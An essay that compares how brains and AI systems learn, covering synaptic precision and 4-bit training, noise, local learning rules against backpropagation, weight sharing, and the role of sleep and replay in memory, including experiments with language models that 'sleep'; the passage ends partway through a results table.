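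Synapses may not need to be very precise. In *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, Barrett and van Rossum (2008) calculated how much a neuron can store if its synapses have only a limited number of strengths. With up to about as many synapses as real neurons have, it can store roughly as much as a neuron whose synapses have unlimited precision.

### Training AI with 4-bit numbers

AI developers have directly tested how much precision learning needs. For years they trained networks with 32-bit and then 16-bit numbers. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely with 8-bit numbers. It had first tested this on smaller models, where the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit numbers. Developers are now trying 4-bit numbers, because a chip can multiply them at least twice as fast as 8-bit ones and with less energy.

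NVFP4, a 4-bit format for Nvidia's recent chips, has 15 distinct values. Each block of 16 numbers shares a scale factor that stretches or shrinks those values to fit, which raises the average to about 4.5 bits per number. That happens to be close to Bartol's and Samavat's estimates for a synapse.

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4 (2025)* describes a 12-billion-parameter model that Nvidia trained on 10 trillion tokens using NVFP4, a 4-bit number format. The model's loss stayed slightly above that of a model trained with 8-bit numbers, but the two did about equally well on most tests of knowledge and reasoning. Switching to 16 bits near the end of training closed part of the gap in loss.

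In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues combined the best techniques from several earlier methods and trained two models on a trillion tokens each. The final loss was less than 1.2% higher than with 16-bit training for the 8-billion-parameter model, and less than 0.81% higher for the 30-billion-parameter model. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports gaps of 0.87% to 4% for different 4-bit methods, in shorter runs with an 8-billion-parameter model.

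Some parts of training still need higher precision. Agrusa and colleagues kept the last 15% of the layers in 16 bits. When they used 4 bits in every layer of the smaller model, training went well for 300 billion tokens and then broke down. They also found that short tests can be misleading because weaker methods often looked better for the first 150 billion tokens.

Developers also keep a more precise master copy of the parameters and round it to 4 bits for each multiplication. A single training step usually changes a parameter by much less than the gap between two neighboring 4-bit values, so without the master copy, rounding would erase most changes. These experiments therefore show that a network can calculate with 4-bit numbers, but not that it can store everything it learns in them. In Li and van Rossum's caching model of the brain, the temporary part of a synapse's strength could do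 a similar job to the master copy.

By the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, closing a 1.2% gap in loss takes about 1.3 times as much computation. The Chinchilla formula gives about 1.5 times for a model of that size. Exact arithmetic therefore improves training efficiency by 0.1 to 0.2 orders of magnitude compared with 4-bit arithmetic, but 4-bit multiplications are faster and can save more time and energy than the extra computation uses.

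But 4-bit rounding is much less noisy than a synapse. It changes a typical number by around a tenth, while a synapse that fails three times out of four has an error larger than its signal. Dropout, a training technique that silences units of a network at random, is a better comparison for noise as large as the synapse's.

### When noise helps

In its original form, dropout silenced about half the units in a layer for each training example, which made the error in each unit's signal as large as the signal itself. Networks trained this way often performed better on new examples. Dropout makes it harder for a large network to memorize the quirks of a small training set, because no unit can depend on any other being active. Techniques that prevent such memorizing are called regularization.

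Bartol and colleagues suggest that unreliable synapses could do the same for the brain. This is plausible because the brain has a huge number of synapses for the amount it experiences. Developers often leave dropout out of large language models, which see most of their training text only once and so have less opportunity to memorize it. Methods without randomness can also limit memorization, such as the strong weight decay that helped Kim and colleagues train large networks on little text.

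Noise can also represent uncertainty. A network whose connections vary at random will give a range of answers to the same question. A wide range can show that the network hasn't learned enough to settle the question, but only if its connections vary most where it has learned least. Malkin and colleagues found that connections became more reliable after large changes, which fits this idea. A machine can get a similar result by comparing the answers of several separately trained networks, though this takes more computation.

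Exploration needs variety too, since an animal that always repeats the best action it knows never finds a better one. In 2005, Bence Ölveczky and colleagues temporarily silenced one brain region in young zebra finches that were learning to sing, and the birds' songs became much more repetitive. However, the variation came from a dedicated circuit, so this result is not evidence that the rest of the brain benefits from noise. AI systems that learn by trial and error explore similarly, by choosing some actions at random.

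*Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* (Schug, Benzing and Steger, 2021) tested whether random release could save energy. Each connection in its artificial network had a strength and a probability of transmitting. Connections that received large corrections during training became more likely to transmit, and those that received small corrections became less likely to, down to a minimum of 25%. The paper used the total average strength of the connections as a proxy for energy use.

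After learning to recognize handwritten digits, the network had a few reliable connections and many unreliable ones. It extracted more information per unit of energy than a network with exact connections. But a third network, whose connections all had the same fixed probability of transmitting, used more energy than the exact one. The energy saving therefore came from learning which connections mattered rather than from random failure itself.

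Schug and colleagues then used the release probabilities to protect old memories. They trained the network on five tasks in turn, each with a new pair of digits to sort into odd and even, and made its most reliable connections the slowest to change. It forgot the first task more slowly than an ordinary network with exact connections and no such protection. Here too, the randomness may not be essential, because the release probability indicates how important a connection is, and a machine can store that importance as an extra number beside each parameter.

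### How much a machine gains from choosing its noise

A machine can use noise in one step of a calculation and leave it out of the next. Developers turn dropout off after training. The 4-bit methods are even more selective. Suppose a correction of 0.2 has to become a whole number. Ordinary rounding always turns it into 0, so even many small corrections in the same direction would have no effect. Random rounding turns it into 1 a fifth of the time, which gives the right result on average. Agrusa and colleagues found that being right on average mattered mainly for the error signals that drive learning. For the other numbers, keeping each rounding error small worked at least as well.

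Freedom from noise and imprecision probably adds little headroom, because developers already use it. The 4-bit results indicate that exact arithmetic is worth less than a factor of two, and dropout shows that networks can learn well with much larger errors. Precision mainly saves a machine the time and energy that a brain uses to average out noise.

The gain could be much larger if the brain copes with noise by duplicating its signals. If ten neurons carried each signal so that their errors averaged out, connecting one group of ten to another would take up to 100 synapses, where an exact machine would need one connection. Removing the duplicates could cut computation by up to a factor of 100, which is as much as Davidson and Houlden allow for all the brain's physical constraints together.

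It is unclear how much duplication of this kind the cortex contains. Shared noise makes it less effective, and it uses energy that the brain has little of to spare. Neurons with similar signals may also differ in useful ways, in which case a machine that replaced them with one exact unit would lose some of what the brain had learned.

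## Learning with only local signals and no shared weights

A noisy synapse could still learn well if it received accurate instructions for how to change. In AI training, backpropagation calculates these instructions, but it needs information that a synapse doesn't seem to have. Local updates and the lack of weight sharing are two of the three physical constraints behind Forethought's guess of a 3- to 100-fold gain.

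### How backpropagation corrects a network

A simple example network has one input, two hidden units called A and B, and one output unit. The input is 2. A multiplies it by 0.5 and B by 1, so their signals are 1 and 2. The output unit multiplies A's signal by 3 and B's by −1 and adds the results, which gives 1. The correct answer is 2, so the output is too low by 1.

Backpropagation calculates how much the strength, or weight, of each connection affects the output. It then changes each weight by a fixed fraction of that effect, here 0.01.

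| Connection | Weight | Effect on the output | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to A | 0.5 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0.56 |
| Input to B | 1 | 2 × −1 = −2 | 0.98 |
| A to output | 3 | 1 | 3.01 |
| B to output | −1 | 2 | −0.98 |

With the new weights, the output is 1.45, so one step removes almost half the error. The weight from the input to A changes most because A has a strong connection to the output. The weight from the input to B falls because B's signal lowers the output. Calculating these two changes requires the weights from A and B to the output, 3 and −1.

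In a deeper network, the method starts from the error at the output and works backward, one layer at a time:

error of a unit = slope × sum of (weight × error) over all the units it feeds

A unit's slope is how much its signal responds to a small change in its input. The correction to a weight is the receiving unit's error times the sending unit's signal. The backward pass computes the corrections for all the weights together and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. For a model with a trillion parameters, testing each weight separately would take a trillion forward passes.

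### Why a synapse can't follow the same rule

According to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), the evidence suggests that changes at a cortical synapse depend only on the activity of the two neurons it connects, possibly adjusted by a chemical signal that reaches many synapses at once. Backpropagation also needs the strengths of other synapses. In the example, changing the synapse from the input to A would require the number 3, which is the strength of a synapse on a different neuron.

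Axons normally carry spikes in one direction, so A has no direct way to get that number. The brain has many feedback connections that could carry errors backward, but each would have to match the strength of the corresponding forward connection and keep matching it as both changed. Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem.

*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a survey of how neural networks compute and learn, lists further obstacles. The network has to store every layer's activity until the error arrives, and it can't start the backward pass until the forward pass has finished. Backpropagation also needs the slope of each unit's response, but a neuron either fires or doesn't, so its response has no well-defined slope.

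### Learning rules that use local signals

In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that feedback connections don't have to match the forward ones. Their method, feedback alignment, sends errors back through fixed random weights. Suppose the example's feedback weights are 1 for A and 2 for B, instead of 3 and −1. The weight from the input to A then rises by 0.02, but the weight from the input to B rises by 0.04 when it should fall. The output improves only to 1.09.

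Feedback alignment works because the forward weights gradually adapt to the feedback weights. B's signal is now stronger, so the next correction makes a larger increase to the weight from B to the output. Over many steps, that weight tends to become positive, like the corresponding feedback weight, and the random feedback starts to push the earlier weights in roughly the right direction. A variant called direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to every layer through separate random weights, so all the layers can update at once.

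Predictive coding, the idea that the brain suppresses input it has correctly predicted, also leads to a learning rule. Each layer predicts the next layer's activity, and separate error neurons signal the difference. During training, the output stays fixed at the correct answer while the hidden activity settles where the total squared error is smallest. In the example, unit A's activity moves from 1 to 1.27 and unit B's from 2 to 1.91. These shifts have the same ratio, 3 to −1, as the errors backpropagation calculates for them. Each synapse then changes by the product of the error at one end and the signal at the other, both available locally.

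Predictive coding takes many rounds of computation to settle before each update. It also needs connections in both directions between neurons, with matching strengths, although the two connections could learn to match because they have access to the same signals. It gives exactly the same corrections as backpropagation only under special assumptions.

In 2022, Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize backpropagation in the 1980s, proposed a learning method with no backward pass. *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) describes his forward-forward method, in which the network makes two forward passes and each layer has its own goal. One pass uses a real example, such as a picture of a 7 with the label "7" written into some of its pixels. The other uses a false example, such as the same picture labeled "4". Each layer learns to be very active for real examples and less active for false ones.

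Hinton measured a layer's activity by the sum of its squared signals, which is 1² + 2² = 5 for the hidden layer in the example. Training on a real example strengthens each connection in proportion to the signals at its two ends, and training on a false one weakens it. To classify a new picture, the network tries every label and picks the one that produces the most activity.

But a layer trained only on its own objective may discard information that later layers need. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives this as a possible reason language models learn less well when each block of layers is trained on a separate objective.

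### One set of weights in many places

An image-recognition network might detect vertical edges with a filter of nine weights covering 3 × 3 pixels. A convolutional network uses the same nine weights at every position in the image. With 1,024 positions, a network that doesn't share weights needs 9,216 weights, and each filter has to learn to detect edges from whatever appears at its own position. Language models also apply the same weights to every token, whatever its position in the text.

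*The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (Mori and Weber, 2026) calculates the advantage of weight sharing in a simplified mathematical model. Two networks learned to reproduce the outputs of a third. One used the same filter at every position, and the other used a separate filter for each. When the contents of the positions were unrelated, the network with the shared filter learned faster by a factor exactly equal to the number of positions. Each example gives the shared filter a correction from every position, but gives each separate filter only one. Both networks do the same number of multiplications per example, so sharing reduces the computation needed as well as the data.

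Neighboring parts of a real image are usually related, which can reduce the shared filter's advantage. When Mori and Weber added such correlations and gave both networks the same step size, the separate filters sometimes learned faster. When each network used its own best step size, the separate filters did better in short training runs and the shared filter in long ones.

A brain can get some of the benefit of weight sharing by using the same neurons at different times. The eye sees sharply only in a small central area, which it moves around a scene, so the same neurons process many places in turn. Spoken words also reach the same neurons one after another, whereas a language model in training processes all the words of a text at once and needs shared weights to treat them alike. The lack of weight sharing therefore probably hinders the brain less in language than in vision.

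### Early tests of the cost

In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018) tested local methods on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Feedback alignment did quite well on handwritten digits but reached only 6.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 28.6% for backpropagation. Target propagation, which sends back desired activity instead of errors, stayed below 2%. None of these networks shared weights. A network with both backpropagation and weight sharing reached 36.1%. Bartunov and colleagues cautioned that researchers had spent years refining network designs that suit backpropagation.

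In *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks*, Pogodin, Lillicrap and colleagues (2021) isolated the effect of weight sharing by training networks with and without it, using backpropagation for both. Without shared weights, accuracy fell from 63.5% to 46.7% on ImageNet and from 88.3% to 80.9% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Training the network without shared weights on 16 shifted versions of each CIFAR-10 photograph raised its accuracy to 85.0%, which recovered only a little over half the loss and took about 16 times as much computation.

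They then asked whether a brain could copy weights using local signals. In their model, extra connections link neurons that do the same job at different positions. During a sleep-like phase, these connections give the whole group the same input. Each neuron weakens its active synapses if it responds more strongly than the group's average and strengthens them if it responds less strongly, until all the neurons in the group have nearly the same weights.

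Copying weights every 2,560 images brought ImageNet accuracy back to 59.3%, and copying them every 25,600 images brought it to 54.5%. To save time in these runs, Pogodin and colleagues averaged the weights directly instead of simulating the neurons. The scheme depends on very precise connections within each group, and there is no direct evidence that the brain copies weights this way.

A brain might also learn feedback weights that match its forward weights. In the Kolen–Pollack method, the weights of a forward connection and its corresponding feedback connection receive the same corrections, and both slowly decay. The corrections don't change the difference between the two weights, so the decay gradually removes it. Al Mubasher and Awad report that a large convolutional network trained this way reached 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 77.1% for backpropagation. Another method with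 better-matched feedback came within 0.4 percentage points of backpropagation on a smaller network.

These methods still send a separate error signal back layer by layer, so they don't solve every biological problem. But they show that a network can learn nearly as well without copying its weights directly into the feedback path. Feedback alignment's poor results come largely from inaccurate error signals, which a brain may be able to avoid.

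### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, 2026) improved direct feedback alignment by replacing its random feedback weights with small helper networks. Each helper learns to predict the correct answer from the activity at one point in the main network. The slopes of the helper's response serve as the feedback weights, which therefore change with the input, as in backpropagation.

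| ImageNet accuracy | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| Direct feedback alignment | 44.2% | 0.7% |
| With helper networks | 61.3% | 66.3% |

Learning in these tests was only partly local, because Lin and colleagues divided each network into three blocks and used ordinary backpropagation within each. Using more blocks lowered accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the helper method reached 85.4% with four blocks and 81.5% with sixteen, compared with 92.2% for full backpropagation.

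Forward-forward has improved too. *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks* (2026) puts Hinton's original version at roughly 54% to 59% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding*, Gong, Staszewski and Xu (2025) were the first to apply a version of forward-forward successfully to ImageNet, reaching 51.6% accuracy. The remaining gap has no simple explanation. The free-riding paper fixed a fault that left later layers too little to learn once earlier layers had met the goal, but accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

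Researchers have made predictive coding work in much deeper networks, but only on easier tasks. In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) trained networks of up to 128 layers on simple classification problems, with results competitive with existing benchmarks. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) describes the method's main challenge as training very deep networks on datasets as large as ImageNet.

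The clearest evidence on computation comes from *Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation* (2022), in which Filipovich, Cappelli and colleagues trained language models of 57 million to 509 million parameters on 30 billion tokens. By their fitted curves, reducing the loss by a tenth takes about 4.4 times as much computation with backpropagation and 14 times as much with direct feedback alignment. The disadvantage of direct feedback alignment therefore roughly triples with each such reduction. It grows about a hundredfold over four reductions, which together lower the loss by about a third.

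Filipovich and colleagues also favored direct feedback alignment in the comparison by using backpropagation inside each block and leaving that computation out of the total. Even when they assumed that all computation beyond the forward pass was free, direct feedback alignment was never the more efficient choice. These results apply to only one local rule, though, and they didn't test learned feedback.

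### Knowledge tied to one device

Hinton proposed the forward-forward algorithm partly with cheap, low-power analog chips in mind. Backpropagation needs an exact description of the forward pass to calculate how each weight affects the error. A digital chip provides one because it does the same arithmetic every time. The parts of an analog chip would vary, as neurons do, but a local rule can still train the chip because it uses whatever signals the parts produce.

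Weights that compensate for the peculiarities of one device's parts work only in that device. Hinton called this mortal computation because the knowledge is lost when the hardware fails. The weights of a digital network work on any suitable chip, so thousands of chips can run the same model on different texts. They can then average their corrections, because a correction calculated on one copy applies to all of them. This greatly increases throughput but doesn't make training more efficient.

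### How chips and brains favor different rules

AI chips impose their own restrictions. Al Mubasher and Awad explain that the chips work best when they multiply large blocks of numbers for many examples at once, which suits backpropagation much better than scattered, independent updates. The computer scientist Sara Hooker calls this kind of effect the hardware lottery, because an idea can succeed by fitting the machines researchers happen to have.

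Weight sharing also suits AI chips. Without it, a layer does the same number of multiplications, but the chip has to store and fetch a separate filter for every position. Bartunov and colleagues had to make their ImageNet network smaller because of this, and Pogodin and colleagues halved the width of theirs. The brain never has to fetch its weights, so it would save much less by sharing them.

Hardware built for local rules could still save time and energy. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) points out that layers would exchange less information and could update in parallel. Lin and colleagues estimate that parallel updates would shorten the backward pass of one network from 3.45 to 0.78 milliseconds. But local methods may need extra parts. In one experiment from *The Price of Locality* (2026), giving every layer its own next-token predictor raised a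 language model's size from 124 million to 587 million parameters.

New hardware still needs a good learning rule. Intel's Loihi chip can update its connections locally, but developers still train most large networks of spiking units on ordinary AI chips, using a form of backpropagation.

Because the brain's learning rule evolved together with its cells, it may depend on properties that would be defects in a chip. Predictive coding, for example, needs time for activity to settle, which could suit a brain whose neurons respond gradually anyway. A developer who copied the brain's rule onto an AI chip could lose this match between rule and hardware, but replacing the rule with backpropagation could lose whatever it does well.

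### How much machines could gain

No single number describes how much extra computation these restrictions require. With learned feedback, closing the gap of about one percentage point on ImageNet would probably take less than twice as much computation. Without weight sharing, even 16 times as much computation didn't close the gap on CIFAR-10, though copying the weights recovered most of the lost accuracy on ImageNet. At large scale, language models trained with direct feedback alignment could need more than 100 times as much computation.

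These figures measure how much an artificial network loses under these restrictions. Forethought's guess is about how much a brain-like learner would gain without them. The two amounts are equal only if the brain uses a learning rule like those in the experiments, and nobody knows which rule it uses.

If the brain's learning rule resembles the weaker local methods, it is a handicap that machines already avoid by using backpropagation. Al Mubasher and Awad found no strictly local rule that matches backpropagation on the full ImageNet task or in large language models. In 2023 Hinton suggested that backpropagation might be better than the brain's rule, because language models hold far more knowledge than a person with about a hundredth as many connections. But those models are also trained on far more text than any person reads, so this is better evidence of how much a network can store than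 of how efficiently it learns.

The brain's rule could instead be better than backpropagation in ways researchers don't yet understand. Bartunov and colleagues argue that the brain must have a powerful general learning method, since people learn complex tasks that have little to do with their evolution. If so, the failure of known local rules may mean only that researchers haven't found the right one.

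In 2024 Yuhang Song and colleagues found some direct evidence for this possibility. They studied networks that, as in predictive coding, let their activity settle before changing any weights. In small simulations, these networks often learned faster than networks trained with backpropagation when given one example at a time, and new learning disturbed old knowledge less. They gave the example of a bear that expects to hear water and smell fish at a river. If an injured ear keeps the bear from hearing the water, backpropagation also weakens its expectation of smelling fish. Letting activity settle first largely avoids this.

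The brain's advantage may also come from something other than its rule for changing synapses. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argues that no known general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years in varied virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours. He expects the missing algorithm to be a different kind of reinforcement learning, in which a system plans with a model of the world. Such a system might still train well with backpropagation, so it could combine the brain's advantage with those of machine learning.

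Better error signals are unlikely to bring a very large gain, because people already learn so well. Forethought estimates that human learning is 10,000 times as efficient as AI training. If local updates made the brain 100 times less efficient, its other advantages would have to make it a million times as efficient as AI training. The brain's error signals are probably fairly accurate, in which case the gain from replacing them would be near or below the bottom of the 3 to 100 range. Weight sharing could add more, mainly in vision, unless the brain already copies what it learns from one place to another.

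## Sleep and time spent offline

The weight-copying scheme that Pogodin and colleagues proposed runs during a sleep-like phase, when the network receives no outside input. People sleep about eight hours a day, which leaves 16 for new experience. A person who could go without sleep without ill effects would have at most 1.5 times as much time to learn.

Davidson and Houlden's factor of 3 for longer study hours already includes a factor of 1.5 for not sleeping. The other factor of 2 comes from using all of a person's waking hours. The gain from not sleeping would be smaller than 1.5 if the brain does some of its learning during sleep.

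### Replaying the day

The leading theory of how sleep helps memory is active systems consolidation. The hippocampus records the day's events quickly, while the neocortex learns slowly and stores knowledge long term. During slow-wave sleep, the deepest stage, hippocampal neurons repeat patterns of activity from earlier in the day. This replay gradually strengthens connections within the neocortex until the neocortex can retrieve the memories without the hippocampus.

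Replay is easiest to observe in rats. As a rat runs along a track, certain hippocampal neurons fire one after another, each at its own place. When the rat later sleeps, many of them fire again in the same order during ripples, which are bursts of fast electrical waves lasting about a tenth of a second. According to *A hidden Markov model for decoding and the analysis of replay*, replay runs about 20 times as fast as the original experience in the hippocampus and 5 to 10 times as fast in the cortex. In *Hippocampal replay of experience at real-world speeds*, Denovellis, Gillespie and colleagues (2021) also found replay that ran no faster than a rat moves.

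People replay experiences too. *Learned Motor Patterns Are Replayed in Human Motor Cortex during Sleep* reports that implanted electrodes recorded a newly practiced sequence of activity returning overnight. In *Targeted memory reactivation elicits temporally compressed reactivation linked to spindles*, Abdellahi, Rakowska and colleagues (2026) estimated the speed of replay in 48 people. They learned sequences of finger presses, each with its own tone, and heard the tones again during slow-wave sleep. Scalp electrodes then picked up patterns resembling those for the finger presses, but 3 to 20 times faster, with 20 the highest speed the method could test.

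If replay ran at 10 to 20 times the original speed for 5% of an eight-hour night, it could cover four to eight hours of the day's experience.

### Weakening synapses

Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli proposed that sleep also restores the brain's capacity to learn. Learning while awake mostly strengthens synapses. As more of a neuron's inputs become strong, more patterns of input can make it fire, so it responds less selectively. Strong synapses also use more energy. Under this hypothesis, the sleeping brain reactivates old and new memories together, keeps the synapses that are active most strongly and consistently, and weakens the rest. An awake brain would have trouble comparing synapses this way, because its activity depends on what the animal is doing at the time.

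Some physical evidence supports this. In 2017 Luisa de Vivo and colleagues, including Tononi and Cirelli, measured nearly 7,000 synapses in the mouse cortex. The area of contact between neurons was about 18% smaller after sleep than after time awake.

Artificial networks can weaken their connections without going offline, because weight decay works during ordinary training.

### The dispute over waste clearance

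Sleep may also help clean the brain. In 2013 Lulu Xie and colleagues reported that the fluid-filled space between brain cells expands by about 60% when mice sleep or are under anesthesia. *Mapping the Brain's Glymphatic System* recounts that they also found the sleeping brain removes amyloid-β, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, more quickly. They proposed that fluid flows in along arteries, passes through the tissue and carries waste out along veins.

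Miao, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Brain clearance is reduced during sleep and anesthesia*, tracked fluorescent molecules in the brains of mice and found instead that clearance slowed in both states. Other researchers dispute the proposed mechanism, fluid flow. *Rethinking the Conditions and Mechanism for Glymphatic Clearance* accepts that clearance is greatest during rest and sleep, but objects that much of the evidence for fluid flow comes from a small area of cortex in anesthetized mice. In *Contrast Agent Clearance Dynamics and Diffusion in the Mouse Brain*, researchers tracked molecules of two sizes and found that they spread mainly by diffusion.

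Studies in people partly support the original claim. *Modifiable glymphatic-related brain clearance physiology in humans*, a 2026 review, reports that a tracer left the brain less readily after a night without sleep. In a trial with 39 participants, morning blood samples contained more amyloid-β and tau, two proteins linked to Alzheimer's, after normal sleep than after sleep loss, probably because more of both had left the brain. However, according to the review, no single method measures the whole clearance process.

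A computer has no such waste to remove. If people sleep mainly to clean their brains, a machine can avoid the entire cost.

### Memory after a night's sleep and after a day awake

If sleep is part of learning, people should remember more after sleeping than after an equal time awake. Guttesen, Harrington and colleagues tested this with 238 participants across two online experiments in *Does overnight memory consolidation support next-day learning?* (2025). Participants learned 60 word pairs in the evening or the morning, then took a test on half the pairs immediately and on the other half 12 hours later.

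| | Recalled immediately | Recalled after 12 hours | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, slept | 61% | 33% | 28 |
| First experiment, stayed awake | 56% | 19% | 37 |
| Second experiment, slept | 54% | 32% | 22 |
| Second experiment, stayed awake | 58% | 25% | 33 |

Sleep prevented a loss of 9 percentage points in one experiment and 11 in the other, or 0.60 and 0.77 standard deviations. Other careful studies have found smaller effects. In *Data from “A Registered Report Testing the Effect of Sleep on DRM False Memory”*, people recalled an average of 17.3 words after sleep and 13.4 after time awake, a difference of about 0.26 standard deviations.

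Better recall after sleep doesn't prove that the sleeping brain does anything to memories. People who stay awake keep taking in new information, which can interfere with what they learned earlier, so sleep might help only by protecting memories from that interference for a few hours.

Abel, Nickl and colleagues (2023), in *The role of sleep for memory consolidation*, tried to separate these explanations by repeating an influential 2006 experiment with 120 students instead of 48. The students learned 20 word pairs perfectly. Twelve hours later, half of them learned a second list that paired the same first words with new ones. Those who learned the second list recalled 78% of the original pairs if they had slept and 54% if they had stayed awake. Those who didn't recalled 97% and 95%, respectively. Sleep therefore seemed to make the memories more resistant to later interference.

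But scores of 95% and above leave almost no room for sleep to make a difference, so the contrast could be misleading. In *Does sleep protect memories against interference?*, Bailes, Caldwell and colleagues (2020) had failed to replicate a similar experiment with about 100 participants. Abel and colleagues consider the question unsettled despite their own positive result.

Other effects of sleep on memory have been short-lived or hard to repeat. In *Sleep bolsters schematically incongruent memories*, people who slept remembered more after 12 hours than people who stayed awake, but the difference had faded by 24 hours, when both groups had slept. *Future-relevant memories are not selectively strengthened during sleep* did not confirm an earlier finding that sleep selectively strengthens memories people expect to need.

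### The cost of a lost night

In *Sleep Deprivation and Memory* (2021), Newbury, Crowley and colleagues combined fifty years of studies in which people missed at least one full night of sleep. Missing a night after learning lowered memory scores by 0.28 standard deviations on average, and by less if people could catch up on sleep before the test. Missing a night before learning lowered scores by 0.62 standard deviations. In Guttesen and colleagues' first experiment, a drop of that size would be about 11 percentage points, or nearly a fifth of what participants recalled immediately.

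Both averages are probably too high. Newbury and colleagues found signs that studies with weak results often went unpublished, and most of the published ones had too few participants to detect effects of this size reliably.

The larger effect of sleep loss before learning fits the idea that sleep restores capacity, but it could also arise because tired people pay less attention. Guttesen and colleagues' experiments avoid part of this problem because nobody missed a night's sleep. After the 12 hours, participants learned 30 new word pairs. Those who had just slept did no better than those who had been awake all day, and in the second experiment they did worse by 0.52 standard deviations. The sleep group took the test in the morning and felt sleepier, which could have hidden some benefit. Still, an ordinary day doesn't seem to use up much of the brain's capacity for learning word pairs.

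### Interrupting and prompting replay

Stronger evidence that sleep plays an active part comes from experiments that disrupt replay directly. A computer detects the start of a ripple in a sleeping rodent and triggers an electrical pulse that cuts the ripple short. *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation* reports that doing this after training causes marked deficits in spatial memory. Rats that have already learned one set of associations normally learn related ones quickly. *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema* reports that, in four rats with such prior learning, interrupting ripples during sleep and rest after new training interfered with this faster learning.

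Ripples also occur in awake animals, but these seem to matter less for at least some kinds of memory. *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations* (Deceuninck, Kloosterman and de la Prida, 2024) reports that rats still memorized locations normally when their awake ripples were interrupted. *Sleep loss diminishes hippocampal reactivation and replay* reports that rats kept awake still produced ripples, but their replay deteriorated and was still impaired when they finally slept, so staying awake did not simply postpone replay.

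Researchers can also encourage replay by repeating a sound or smell from a lesson while the learner sleeps, as Abdellahi and colleagues did with tones. In *Promoting memory consolidation during sleep* (2020), Hu, Chiu and colleagues combined 91 such experiments with a total of 2,004 participants. The cues improved memory by about 0.3 standard deviations. The cues worked during non-REM sleep, which includes slow-wave sleep, but had no reliable effect during REM sleep, the stage most associated with dreaming, or while people were awake.

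Some of the benefit of sleep may require only a break from new information. *Resting States and Memory Consolidation* found no significant benefit from a short waking rest in its own experiment, but an average benefit of 0.38 standard deviations when it combined its results with those of 11 earlier studies. *Should we all just take 10?* (Parra, Zhang and Radvansky, 2026) reviewed 51 studies and noted that many found no significant effect, particularly in healthy young adults.

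Sleep probably helps the brain learn, but the measured effects are modest. These experiments mostly test word lists and simple skills over a day or two, so they could miss a benefit that builds up over years.

### Why a machine might need time offline

Training an artificial network on a new task can make it forget an old one, and replaying the old task can prevent this. Suppose a unit with two inputs, both with a weight of 1, has learned to output 2 when both inputs are 1. A new task requires an output of 3 when only the first input is 1. Training on the new task alone raises the first weight to 3 and leaves the second unchanged, because the second input is 0. The unit then outputs 4 on the old task. Alternating between the tasks leads to weights of 3 and −1, which solve both.

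In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly argued that this problem explains why the brain has two memory systems. The hippocampus can store a new event immediately without disturbing the neocortex, and replay then mixes the event with older knowledge a little at a time.

AI developers use a similar method called experience replay. DeepMind's 2015 system for playing Atari games stored its last million steps of play and trained on random samples of them, so it used a typical step about eight times. Unlike an animal, it did this while still playing. Language models train on a mix of old and new material from the start because their training data is shuffled. Shuffling doesn't help a model that has to keep learning after its training ends, unless its developers store the old data and train the model on it again.

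Some methods work without stored examples. *Phasor Agents* (2026) describes sleep replay consolidation, which Timothy Tadros and colleagues introduced in 2022. The method alternates ordinary training with offline periods in which the network's own activity changes its connections, and it reduces the loss of old knowledge.

### Language models that sleep

Recent experiments have given language models time to process what they have read. In 2025 Kevin Lin and colleagues had a model study a document and write down useful inferences before it received any questions. On mathematical problems, the model then needed about one-fifth as much computation to answer with the same accuracy. The preparation also takes computation, so it saves the most when many questions concern the same document.

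In *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026) used offline time to change the model itself. A language model can refer directly only to recent text, which it clears to make room for more. Their models also had fast weights, a small set of connections that change as the model reads. Just before clearing the text, a model went over it several times with no new input and updated its fast weights on each pass.

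Researchers tested two models on arithmetic word problems padded with distracting text, so that most of a problem was no longer available to the model when it had to answer. With four passes instead of one, the first model's accuracy rose from 42% to 62% on problems with six operations and from 21% to 27% on those with eight. The second model improved less with six passes, from 74% to 81% and from 35% to 39%. The extra passes helped the models learn more from the same text without slowing down their answers, but the computation needed for training rose roughly in proportion to the number of passes.

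Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) built a fuller version of the cycle in *Language Models Need Sleep*. Their model has several memory blocks that update at different rates. During sleep, it activates a few new parameters in a slower block, trains them to reproduce what a faster block has learned, and then clears temporary parameters from the faster block. The older parameters stay fixed during this transfer, which protects what they hold. In a second phase, called dreaming, the model writes its own practice material, and training rewards material that improves its later performance.

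In one test, the model read passages and then answered questions about them without access to the text. The table compares its results with those of SEAL, a 2025 method that also trains a model on material the model wrote.

| Method | Accuracy after one passage | Accuracy after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary training on the passages | 33.4% | 32.0% |
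| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
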